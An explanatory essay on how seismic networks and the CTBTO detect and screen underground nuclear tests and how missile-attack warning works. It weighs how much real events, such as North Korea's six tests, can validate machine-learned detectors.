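# Seismic detection of nuclear tests and warning of nuclear attack: how much real events matter for trusting machine-learned detectors

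## How nuclear tests and nuclear attacks are detected

Seismic detection of nuclear tests means finding underground nuclear explosions in records of ground motion and telling them apart from earthquakes. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, and seismometers recorded a large share of the underground ones, so anyone who builds a detector today can run it on real explosions and count its mistakes. Attack warning uses satellites, radars and procedures to tell a government that nuclear missiles may be on their way. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Aircraft dropped the two nuclear weapons used in war, in August 1945. Some warning systems have raised false alarms, but no system for detecting a nuclear missile attack has been tested on a real one. This lack of real attacks matters most for machine-learned detectors, which derive their rules from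 examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, because their builders need examples both to train them and to test them.

### Waves from explosions and earthquakes

A sudden disturbance underground sends out two kinds of body wave, which travel through the Earth's interior. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves shake the rock from side to side and move more slowly, so they arrive later. Surface waves, which travel along the ground, are slower still and often cause the largest motions that a distant station records from a shallow event.

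Seismologists turn the size of these motions into a magnitude, a logarithmic measure on which one extra unit means ground motion ten times as large. Test-ban monitoring relies on two magnitude scales. Body-wave magnitude, written mb, comes from P waves with a period of about one second:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

Here A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is its period, and Q corrects for the event's distance and depth. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is measured from surface waves with periods of around 20 seconds. An event's mb and Ms can differ. An explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT (one kiloton) in hard rock has a magnitude of roughly mb 4. Dozens of earthquakes reach that size every day.

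Explosions and earthquakes move rock differently. An explosion pushes outward on all sides at once, so the first motion at every station is a push away from the source, and P waves carry much of the energy. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. This shearing motion makes strong S waves, and its P waves begin as a push in some directions and a pull in others. A perfectly spherical explosion in perfectly uniform rock would make no S waves. Real explosions make some because real rock has layers and cracks and is already under stress, so the difference between explosions and earthquakes is one of degree.

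Explosions and earthquakes can produce very different seismic waves. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* compares recordings from a station in South Korea of North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, and a 2002 earthquake in the same region (CTBTO is the Vienna organisation that monitors for nuclear tests). The explosion produced large P waves and much smaller S waves, while the earthquake produced large S waves and much smaller P waves.

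Surface waves also help distinguish earthquakes from explosions, because at the same body-wave magnitude an earthquake usually has a larger surface-wave magnitude. The usual explanation is that fault slip covers a wider area and lasts longer than an explosion, so more of its energy goes into long-period waves. Seismologists call any measurement that differs between explosions and earthquakes a discriminant. Depth is a cruder discriminant. Nobody can drill deep enough to set off a bomb 50 kilometres down, so an event at that depth is not a nuclear test.

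### One event in the CTBTO's system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but the CTBTO, which is preparing for it to take effect, already runs the treaty's worldwide network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The full design has 337 facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories). At the end of 2025, 307 were certified (293 stations and 14 laboratories), according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A February 2026 statement from CTBTO (2026) gives the same total. A July 2026 fact sheet from CTBTO (2026) gives no newer total but states that over 90 percent are running.

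Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. The treaty provides for 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. At the end of 2025, 45 primary and 110 auxiliary stations were certified. Other stations record sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air (infrasound), or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

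When the ground jolts, seismic waves reach several stations, which send their records to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software there searches each station's record separately for signals and measures their arrival time, their size and the direction they came from. It then has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, a step that seismologists call association. This is hard because more than 100 earthquakes occur on a typical day, and their waves overlap.

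By one o'clock the jolt should appear in the first automatic bulletin, Standard Event List 1 (SEL1), which uses data from the primary seismic stations and the ocean stations. The software then requests records from suitable auxiliary stations and produces SEL2 by four o'clock. SEL2 also includes infrasound data, which arrive later because sound takes longer to cross the atmosphere. SEL3 follows at six o'clock and adds any other data that have arrived. CTBTO explains that all three lists are produced without human review.

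The automatic lists contain many errors. The software can combine signals that line up by chance into a false event, split one event into two, or miss a real one. Analysts therefore review every entry in SEL3. They discard false events, correct the locations of real ones, and search for missed events using other programs and by looking through the waveforms. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues) describes two bulletins that result from this work. The Late Event Bulletin (LEB) includes events recorded by at least three seismic stations, two infrasound stations or two ocean stations. The Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) is stricter, requiring three primary stations and a minimum score for the supporting measurements. The IDC currently aims to issue the REB within ten days, and will have two days once the treaty is in force.

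Between June 1999 and May 2023, the software produced 1.27 million SEL3 events. Over the same period, the analysts listed 945,000 events in the LEB and 760,000 in the REB. Subtracting these totals does not give the share of false events, because the analysts also add events of their own.

Machine learning is already part of this chain. NET-VISA, the IDC's program for association, compares possible sets of events by how probable each set would make the signals that arrived. Analysts have used it for some time to look for missed events. In 2025 the working group where member states' experts settle technical questions approved a larger role for it. According to CTBTO, the list that NET-VISA produces is to become the starting point for the analysts' review, while the analysts' own role stays the same.

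The IDC's software assesses what caused each event only after the REB comes out, in a step called event screening. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, describes the rules. The software ignores events below mb 3.5. For larger events, it computes scores from depth, the comparison of Ms with mb, and any signals in the ocean. A single score that clearly indicates a natural cause is enough to screen the event out. The software also computes a score that compares P and S waves at nearby stations, but the member states' working group decided against using it because it raised the chance of screening out a real explosion.

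In a typical recent year the results look like this:

| Outcome of screening | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural | 32% |
| Not considered (below mb 3.5) | 35% |
| Too little data for any score | 19% |
| Examined and not screened out | 14% |

The REB has listed between 34,000 and 39,000 events in almost every year since 2009, so the last row comes to about 5,000 events a year. Nearly all of them must be harmless, and an event in that row is not necessarily a suspected bomb. Screening removes events that are plainly natural but does not identify explosions. Users of the data do not seem to rely on screening much. Villagrán and colleagues counted 117 subscriptions to the REB and 15 to the screened bulletin.

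### Who decides, and where the treaty stands

The IDC sends raw data and bulletins to the states that have signed the treaty, and each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, often using its own seismologists and intelligence that the CTBTO never sees. Seismic waves alone can't show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion moves the rock in much the same way. Radioactive gas leaking from the site can show it, if enough escapes and the wind carries it to a station.

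The size of an explosion also limits detection. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said in February 2026 that it can now identify events consistent with a nuclear test down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or about three percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He repeated the figure in an August speech (Floyd, 2026). CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) quotes his view that detecting smaller explosions with the same approach would take a much larger network or far more powerful tools for analysing the data.

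By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. It enters into force only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty is in force, no state can demand an on-site inspection, the treaty's last resort in a disputed case. The CTBTO can only rehearse one, as it did with about 250 experts in Namibia in November 2026. Floyd described their work in an interview, Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

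The last confirmed nuclear test was North Korea's, on 3 September 2017. By January 2026 the world had gone longer without a declared or detected test than at any time since 1945, but the moratorium has come under strain. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. In a September 2026 speech, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that no state was openly violating the treaty and that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards a nuclear explosion. The word "openly" allows for the possibility of explosions too small for the network to identify. No state had announced a test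 by the start of December 2026.

### Attack warning

Satellites with infrared sensors give the first warning of an attack. They detect the hot exhaust plume of a large rocket within about a minute of launch, and software estimates where the rocket started and roughly where it is heading. The plume disappears when the engines stop burning, after only a few minutes. Large ground radars then detect the missile or its warheads as they rise above the horizon, and track them well enough to predict where they will land.

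Officers at a warning centre compare the two sources, check the equipment for faults, consider whether an attack makes sense at that moment, and report how confident they are. If they judge the threat real, they alert the country's leaders. A missile fired from one continent to another takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Detection and assessment use up part of that time, so a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to respond before the warheads land. The CTBTO's software takes more than half an hour to complete its first automatic list.

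### Noticing, confirming and identifying

"Detecting" a nuclear explosion or missile attack covers three separate tasks. First, software can pick out a signal, such as a jump in a seismometer's trace. Second, a person or program must confirm that a real event produced the signal, and that the signals at several stations don't match by accident. The third task is to identify the cause, such as an earthquake, mine blast or bomb, which requires different evidence.

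A program can do one of these tasks well and be useless at another. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, built a machine-learning classifier only to confirm that proposed events are real. In their data, analysts had rejected more than 58 percent of the events that the automatic system proposed. Missing signals are one of the analysts' best clues. If stations that should have recorded an event of a given size and place did not, the event is probably false. The classifier scores each candidate by how well the pattern of recorded and missing signals fits what physics predicts. It treats earthquakes and hydrogen bombs alike as real events, so even a perfect score would not show what caused the event.

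Official statements also blur the difference between detecting an event and identifying it. In August 2026 Floyd said that the network could "detect" an explosion of 500 tonnes, but in February the CTBTO had given 500 tonnes as the size from which the network could identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test. The network also records smaller events. The February statement concerned two in June 2020, both far below 500 tonnes, which the stations had recorded and located but whose cause the CTBTO could not assess with confidence. Likewise, the IMS's detection of all six North Korean tests proves that it recorded and located them. It would take a separate test to show whether an automatic classifier would have classified them as explosions without an announcement from Pyongyang.

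The same division holds in attack warning. When a satellite's sensor registers a bright spot, the warning centre has to confirm that a rocket caused it rather than, say, sunlight reflecting off high cloud. It then has to identify whether the rocket is part of an attack, since it may instead be carrying a satellite into orbit or a dummy warhead to a test range. Real launches give the crews plenty of practice at noticing and confirming rockets, but they have never had to correctly identify an attack.

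### Counting a detector's errors

To measure how well a detector does any of these tasks, we need to know what each event really was from a source independent of the detector. This knowledge is called ground truth. For a nuclear test, it may come from the testing state's announcement or from detecting radioactive gas. Sometimes the best available substitute is expert opinion. Cohen and colleagues, for example, counted an event as real if it appeared in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, so their results measure agreement with analysts, who can be wrong.

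Validation means measuring the detector's error rates on a holdout set, which consists of events of known cause that its builders set aside before making it. Without a holdout set, a machine-learned detector can score well by memorising peculiarities of its training examples, such as the noise at one station, and then fail on new explosions.

Take an invented holdout set of 50 explosions and 1,000 earthquakes:

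| | Flagged as explosion | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Earthquakes | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of real target events that the detector flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of other events that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000 earthquakes, or 2 percent. At that rate, 35,000 events a year, roughly the size of the REB, would produce about 700 false alarms. If one secret test took place that year, analysts would have to find it among them. A rate per event means little without the number of events, so people who run warning systems usually state false alarms per year.

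Detectors are rarely tested on equal numbers of nuclear and non-nuclear events. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes an early trial of event screening that used every reviewed event above mb 3.5 from 1996 and 1997. Of more than 30,000 events, two were nuclear tests, both at China's Lop Nor site. That is enough events to measure quite precisely how much natural seismicity a set of rules removes, but with two explosions, the detection rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. No nuclear missile attack has ever occurred, so a warning system's detection rate can't be measured on real attacks at all.

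## Four views of what real events add to trust

Nobody can measure how often a warning system would detect a real nuclear attack, and people disagree about how much this should lower our trust in such a system. Some think that only real attacks could show that a machine-learned detector works. Others think that physics and events that resemble an attack can provide most of the evidence needed. A more sceptical view is that real events are evidence only about similar events, which would weaken the case for seismic detectors as well. A fourth view is that the detector matters less than the checks on its warnings and the time available to respond.

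Writers often hold more than one of these views, and hardly anyone has used them to compare attack warning with test monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) surveys recent writing on the subject but leaves out verification. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) mentions treaty verification in one sentence, as a promising use of AI. Comparing the two fields therefore means extending each view beyond what its supporters wrote.

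Much of the disagreement is about future systems. In 2024, missile-warning software still relied on human-written rules, and human operators checked its output, according to a background paper from SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that at the US Department of Defense, AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

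### Only real attacks could test an attack detector

The argument has four premises:

1. A machine-learned detector takes its rules from examples. Nobody can check the rules by reading them, because they consist of a vast set of numbers.
2. Its errors therefore come to light only when someone compares its output with ground truth.
3. No nuclear missile attack has happened, so there is no ground truth about how the detector responds to one.
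4. A detector whose mistakes could start a nuclear war needs measured error rates before anyone relies on it.

It follows that no machine-learned detector of nuclear attack can earn trust. Lin makes the first two points but does not draw this conclusion.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) state the third premise most bluntly in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, writing that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent nuclear first strike. They were discussing software that searches intelligence for signs of a coming attack. Such signs are ambiguous, since a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate against a strike it fears. Hand-written rules don't solve the problem, because the analysts who write them may not know the real signs either. A machine-learned program could at best report that something was unusual.

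Their example is VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to show when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted the leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. Nobody had a real attack to check the program's warning signs against.

Later writers make similar points. SIPRI's background paper warns that the small number of real nuclear crises makes errors more likely when AI advises commanders. Messmer adds that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could misread a nuclear one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call the lack of data a common concern and argue that it pushes developers towards large language models, whose advice under pressure is also in doubt.

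These warnings are about software that interprets a crisis. Only Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, apply the argument to the sensors that watch for missiles. They expect developers to train the software largely on simulations, because missile launches are rare, and they doubt there will be enough real events to check it.

Years without an attack don't make up for the lack of real attacks on which to test a warning system. Falcone and colleagues point out that such a system correctly reports "no attack" so often that its operators come to think it more accurate than it is. A program that had given that answer every day since 1945 would never have been wrong about a missile attack, but it would be useless because it could never warn of one.

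Quiet years give a good estimate of *f*, the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, because every alarm in them was false. But they provide no evidence about *d*, the detection rate. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds that an attack is under way by *d*/*f*, and a day without an alarm multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose one engineer guesses that *d* is 0.9 and another guesses 0.999. Their values of *d*/*f* differ by only 11 percent, so they nearly agree on how much an alarm should raise the odds. However, their values of 1 − *d* are 0.1 and 0.001, so they disagree by a factor of 100 on how much a day without an alarm should lower the odds.

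So the lack of real attacks weakens trust in a detector's silence more than trust in its alarms. This matters most to a government that fears missing an attack. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials have this fear, while American officials worry more about false alarms. But if a machine-learned detector misreads real attacks altogether, *d* could be close to zero, and its alarms would mean little too.

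Few of these writers would accept the full conclusion. Horowitz and colleagues think more automation could reduce false alarms, and Messmer thinks AI could give leaders more time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who fear AI in nuclear command also expect it to improve early warning. The full conclusion also seems too broad, because it would apply equally to human crews and the hand-written software they use today, neither of which has encountered an attack. A defender of the view can reply that engineers can read hand-written rules and commanders can ask an officer for reasons, but that reply bases trust on understanding instead of real events.

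### Physics and stand-in events can fill most of the gap

People who build detectors know, before they see any examples, why explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently and why a rocket's exhaust is hot. The same physical laws govern common events that are easy to record. If a detector relies on features that those laws explain, its success on common events is evidence about how it will do on a rare one. Real target events are still useful as a final check, but people can have good reason to trust a detector before it has been tested on them.

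Seismologists who add physics to machine learning hold a form of this view. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector with two branches. One branch feeds the seismic record directly to a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match its training examples. The other uses the ratio of P-wave size to S-wave size, a physics-based discriminant. The combined detector did better than the network alone in regions that were new to it. Kong and colleagues suggest that the network fits its training data too closely, while the ratio applies more generally. They call the work a proof of concept, and every explosion in it was chemical, so their method already relies on stand-ins for nuclear tests.

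Human analysts also rely on physics to decide whether a proposed event is real, as Cohen and colleagues describe. They can judge an event unlike any on record in this way, as long as the physics holds.

Test monitoring also has gaps in its supply of real events. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes a way to estimate the yield of very small nuclear tests from gamma rays measured afterwards. The researchers do not expect real data from such tests to be readily available for training, so they use outside knowledge instead. For instance, satellite images of preparations at the site can narrow down when the test took place, and training the models with that information improved their estimates.

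For attack warning, ordinary launches are the best stand-ins for real attacks. A large missile burns fuel in much the same way whether it carries a warhead or a dummy, so a test flight resembles the first minutes of an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a group of scholars who think effective AI could make warning earlier and more accurate. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that some Chinese experts are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and that they want to use machine learning to combine data from different sensors.

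*AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, takes the use of stand-ins much further. It proposes simulating the political forces that lead to conflict, using real data supplemented with synthetic data. Analysts would run the simulation thousands of times to see how wars might break out.

Simulations are a much weaker stand-in for real events when the detector must judge whether a government is attacking. Physics determines what a rocket plume looks like, but no comparable law determines when a government will attack, so the simulation can only be as good as its builders' assumptions about politics. Lin considers judgements of intent inherently risky for AI because they have no clear ground truth. Physical knowledge therefore helps a great deal in detecting and confirming a launch, but much less in identifying an attack. It helps more in seismology, though it still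 can't show that an explosion was nuclear.

### Real events are evidence only about similar events

A holdout set measures how well a detector does on events like those in the set. The next nuclear test may take place in different rock, at a different depth or with a much smaller yield. A government that wants to hide a test will make it different on purpose. If such differences make the detector less accurate, its score on past tests overstates how well it will do on the next one, and the seismic record gives less reason to trust the detector than it seems to.

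Kong and colleagues describe the technical side of this problem, which they call "local generalization", as a machine-learned model performing well only near the data it trained on. They also warn that a network may learn to tell events apart by where or when they happened instead of by their waves. If every explosion in a training set came from one mountain and none of the earthquakes did, a network could get a perfect score by learning to recognise the mountain. A random holdout set would not expose the mistake, because the same mountain would be in both the training and holdout sets.

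A large dataset can make it harder to see how few events it covers. Kong and colleagues had 178,059 records from only 90 explosions, because many stations recorded each explosion and the team cut 21 slightly different time windows from each recording. The extra records help with training, but they are not separate tests of whether the detector can recognise a new explosion. The team also held back whole regions to test that.

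The way Kong and colleagues test their models implies a general argument against relying on past nuclear tests, though they don't make that argument explicitly. Writers on attack warning have a similar worry. Falcone and colleagues imagine a system that misclassifies a new North Korean missile because it was trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese ones. Messmer sees the difference between peacetime data and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

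If this view is right, seismic detectors have less of an advantage over attack warning than they seem to, though attack warning is no better off. A detector that recognised every North Korean test might still miss a small explosion in another country, and its builders would have to rely on physics to argue that it wouldn't.

Taken literally, the view would rule out any learning from experience, since every event differs from every other in some way. Its defenders need to say which differences matter. The rock around an explosion probably matters, and the year of the test probably doesn't. Seismologists can investigate this by trying detectors in new regions, but nobody can arrange a nuclear attack to test a warning system.

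### Trust comes from the process around the detector

Every detector makes mistakes, so on this view we should ask how likely people are to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. Careful review can catch a mediocre detector's errors, but if people rush to respond, even one error from a good detector can lead to catastrophe.

Lin comes close to this position. He lists six conditions that make AI less risky in a nuclear setting, and four of them have little to do with accuracy: low stakes, enough time for people to review the output, the ability to carry on if the AI fails, and safeguards against the worst outcomes. The other two are a clear ground truth and similar uses in the commercial world. Lin thinks an application makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets.

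Lin does not apply his list to test monitoring, but test monitoring would do well on it. Analysts have days for their review and could manage without a machine-learned program, states can check the result themselves, and a wrong entry in a bulletin does not trigger a launch. Attack warning allows only minutes, its data are secret, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

A false alarm in November 1979 shows why accuracy may not be enough. Someone had loaded a training tape into a live computer in the US nuclear command system. Because a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, Lin concludes that an AI combining that data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Only someone able to look beyond the sensor data could have recognised the mistake.

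Independent evidence is the usual protection against such errors. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. If one fault can affect both, as a training tape can, this protection largely disappears.

Military planners use the term "dual phenomenology" for confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor. The Jamestown Foundation article argues that China's interest in merging sensor data could undermine this practice. Officers can't tell whether two kinds of sensor agree unless they know which sensor each piece of data came from.

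How a warning system describes a detection matters too. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with so few, and he reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues note that his screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash of light. If the screen had displayed "flash" instead, it would have left the interpretation to him.

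However, having a person in the process does not guarantee that errors will be caught. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted their automated radar. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists misplaced human trust as a risk separate from technical faults such as poor training data. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, is more pessimistic, saying that staff have so little time to check the machine that they "can only believe" it.

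Falcone and colleagues propose giving a president more time to decide, rather than changing the detector. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. More sensor data, or the impact of the weapons, would show whether the attack was real. The proposal builds on an idea from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. It depends on enough weapons surviving a first strike, and Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive.

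Even this view requires some real events, because the reviewers need testing too. Seismic analysts work on real events every day. Warning officers can rehearse an attack, but nobody knows how often they would recognise a real one.

### The questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone can't settle. The rest depends on six questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

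- **What do North Korea's six tests prove?** They were real nuclear explosions, but six is a small number and all of them took place at one site.
- **Does accuracy travel?** If detectors built on old tests work just as well in new regions, there is less reason to worry that past events are too unlike future ones.
- **Are stand-ins good enough?** The case for physics and stand-ins is much stronger if detectors trained on chemical explosions or simulations also recognise real nuclear tests.
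- **What can attack-warning crews measure?** They can count false alarms and see how well they track ordinary launches. It is less clear how much this tells them about identifying an attack.
- **What happens with small or hidden events?** A state that cheats is likely to keep its tests small, and these are the events for which ground truth is hardest to get.
- **What does human review add?** If reviewers catch most errors when they have days and few when they have minutes, time may matter more than the number of real events on record.

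## What North Korea's six tests can show about a detector

North Korea is the only country that has declared a nuclear test this century, and digital seismometers around the world recorded all six of its tests. The tests are therefore the natural holdout set for a new detector. All six took place in tunnels at one site, Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. The six do not include an alleged test in 2010.

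| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Published yield estimates (kilotons) | IMS seismic stations that recorded it | Radioactive xenon at IMS stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5–2 | 22 | Yes |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1–10.5 | 61 | No |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 7.5–32.5 | 94 | Yes |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.9 | 2–24.4 | 77 | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 3–115 | Over 100 | None reported |
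| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 30–300 | 131 | No |

The magnitudes are from the CTBTO. The US Geological Survey (USGS) magnitudes are 0.2 higher for every test. *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019) collects the published yields. The ranges are wide because nobody outside North Korea has measured a yield directly. Seismologists have to infer it from the waves, and a deeply buried bomb makes smaller waves than a shallow one of the same yield. The paper's preferred estimates run from 1.4 kilotons for the 2006 test to 215–250 kilotons for the 2017 test.

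The ratios between the yields are more certain than the yields themselves. In the American Geophysical Union's press release *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), outside geophysicist Steven Gibbons said that if North Korea revealed one yield, seismologists could accurately calculate the others. Without a revealed yield, the six tests can show whether a detector recognises explosions, but not exactly how small an explosion it can recognise.

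The number of stations that recorded each test rose partly because the network grew. According to the Arms Control Association, 99 seismic stations were operating in 2006, 130 in 2009 and 160 in 2013. The share of stations that recorded each test rose too, from 22 percent in 2006 to 59 percent in 2013. CTBTO also credits the larger size of the 2013 explosion.

### How we know what the six events were

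North Korea announced all six tests. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* recounts that it declared its intention to carry out the first one six days in advance. In 2013 the CTBTO sent data to its member states before North Korea announced the test later that morning. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* reports that the state news agency claimed a successful hydrogen bomb test after the 2017 explosion. Announcements are useful as ground truth because they don't depend on any seismic detector. But governments can lie, and North Korea had reason to exaggerate what it could do.

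The waves provide more evidence, because they came from a known test site in an area with very few natural earthquakes and had the form that an explosion produces. *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment* (Pasyanos, 2021) used models of the six sources in which 72 to 85 percent of the source was an equal push in all directions, a component that pure slip on a fault does not have.

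None of this rules out a large chemical explosion. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) states that the organisation can classify the explosion as nuclear only after detecting radioactivity from it. Its stations never detected any, and by April 2018 the organisation saw very little chance that they would.

The CTBTO has xenon evidence for two of the six tests. In 2006, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, picked up xenon-133 two weeks after the explosion. In 2013, xenon reached stations in Japan and Russia about 55 days after the test. The ratio of two xenon isotopes pointed to nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier, which fits the date of the test. The CTBTO notes that fission also occurs in reactors. Its stations found no xenon from the 2009 test. The xenon readings in early 2016 could have come from a test or from something else, according to the CTBTO's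 *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016). The CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) gives no xenon finding for the fifth test.

The chemical explanation becomes harder to believe as the explosions get bigger. American scientists once set off a chemical explosion of about a kiloton underground in Nevada, so North Korea could perhaps have faked its 2006 test, but the xenon is strong evidence that it didn't. Pasyanos notes that a chemical explosion shakes the ground about twice as hard as a nuclear one of the same yield. Even allowing for this, faking the 2017 test would have taken about 15,000 tonnes of explosives in a mountain tunnel, based on the lowest published estimate.

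The evidence is weakest for 2009, when no xenon was detected and the lowest yield estimate is one kiloton. The USGS lists that event in its catalogue as *M 4.7 Nuclear Explosion*, but adds that it cannot positively identify it as a nuclear test. A programmer who copied only the heading into a training set would leave out that uncertainty.

This doubt matters little for testing a seismic detector, because such a detector can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, and the evidence that all six events were explosions is very good.

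Other events near the site have much less reliable labels. Jemberie (2025), of the US Air Force's monitoring centre, trained a neural network on events in north-east China, close to the test site. Jemberie assumed that events less than five kilometres deep were explosions and deeper ones were earthquakes. The network's answers matched these labels for 62 percent of the shallow events and 83 percent of the deeper ones. Some earthquakes are also shallow, so these scores measure agreement with the depth rule, and the true error rates could be higher or lower.

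### A neural network tried on the six tests

In *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023), Barama, Williams and colleagues trained a detector on older nuclear tests and then tried it on North Korea's. The detector labels a record of P waves as an earthquake, an underground nuclear explosion or noise. Like other convolutional networks, it slides small filters along the record and combines their responses into a decision. It learns from examples which shapes the filters should respond to.

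Barama and Williams (2020) describe an early version of the detector in *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors*. They combined several lists of declassified nuclear tests and gathered recordings of the tests from open seismic networks, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory collection and digitised Soviet records. They kept only the P waves because nuclear explosions often produce no S wave clear enough to identify. The training set had 149,326 earthquake records and 3,523 nuclear ones, and the neural network had ten layers.

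Faint signals made the network less accurate, so the team removed records in which the P wave had less than five times the energy of the background noise. This is sensible for training, but a small secret test would produce many of the faint records that the filter removes. We therefore can't judge from a score on clear records how accurate the network would be on such a test.

The early version quickly reached an accuracy of over 95 percent in validation. That figure could be misleading, because nuclear records made up only 2.3 percent of the earthquake and nuclear records combined. If the validation set had the same mix, a program that labeled all of these records as earthquakes would have been right 97.7 percent of the time. Barama and colleagues report in their 2023 abstract finding "over 95% signals" in the validation set, which could mean telling signals from noise, identifying their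 cause, or both.

The North Korean tests were a harder trial for the network. Barama and colleagues kept them out of the training data, so both the region and the paths between source and station were new. In the abstract, they describe the results as "promising" but give no figure.

A single percentage for all the records would not be enough to judge a detector either. We need its results for each test. The IMS stations in the table recorded the six tests at least 485 times, but only 22 of those records came from the 2006 test. A detector could get all 22 wrong and the rest right, and still score 95 percent, despite failing on the smallest explosion, which is the one most like a test that a government might try to hide.

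### What six out of six would prove

Suppose a detector did recognise all six tests. Let *d* be its true detection rate, and assume for now that the tests are independent, meaning that success on one makes success on another no more likely. The chance of catching all *n* of *n* explosions is then *d*ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of *d* if it would make such a good result less than 5 percent likely. Setting *d*ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest value that survives:

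lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector catches all six explosions, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.61. A detector that misses 39 percent of explosions would still catch all six about one time in twenty, so a perfect score isn't enough to rule it out.

| Independent explosions, all caught | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
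| 6 | 0.61 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

A detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 tests to show a detection rate of at least 95 percent. Missing one of the six North Korean tests would reduce the lower bound on its detection rate from 0.61 to 0.42. Attack warning has no real events to test a detector on, so any detection rate from 0 to 1 remains possible.

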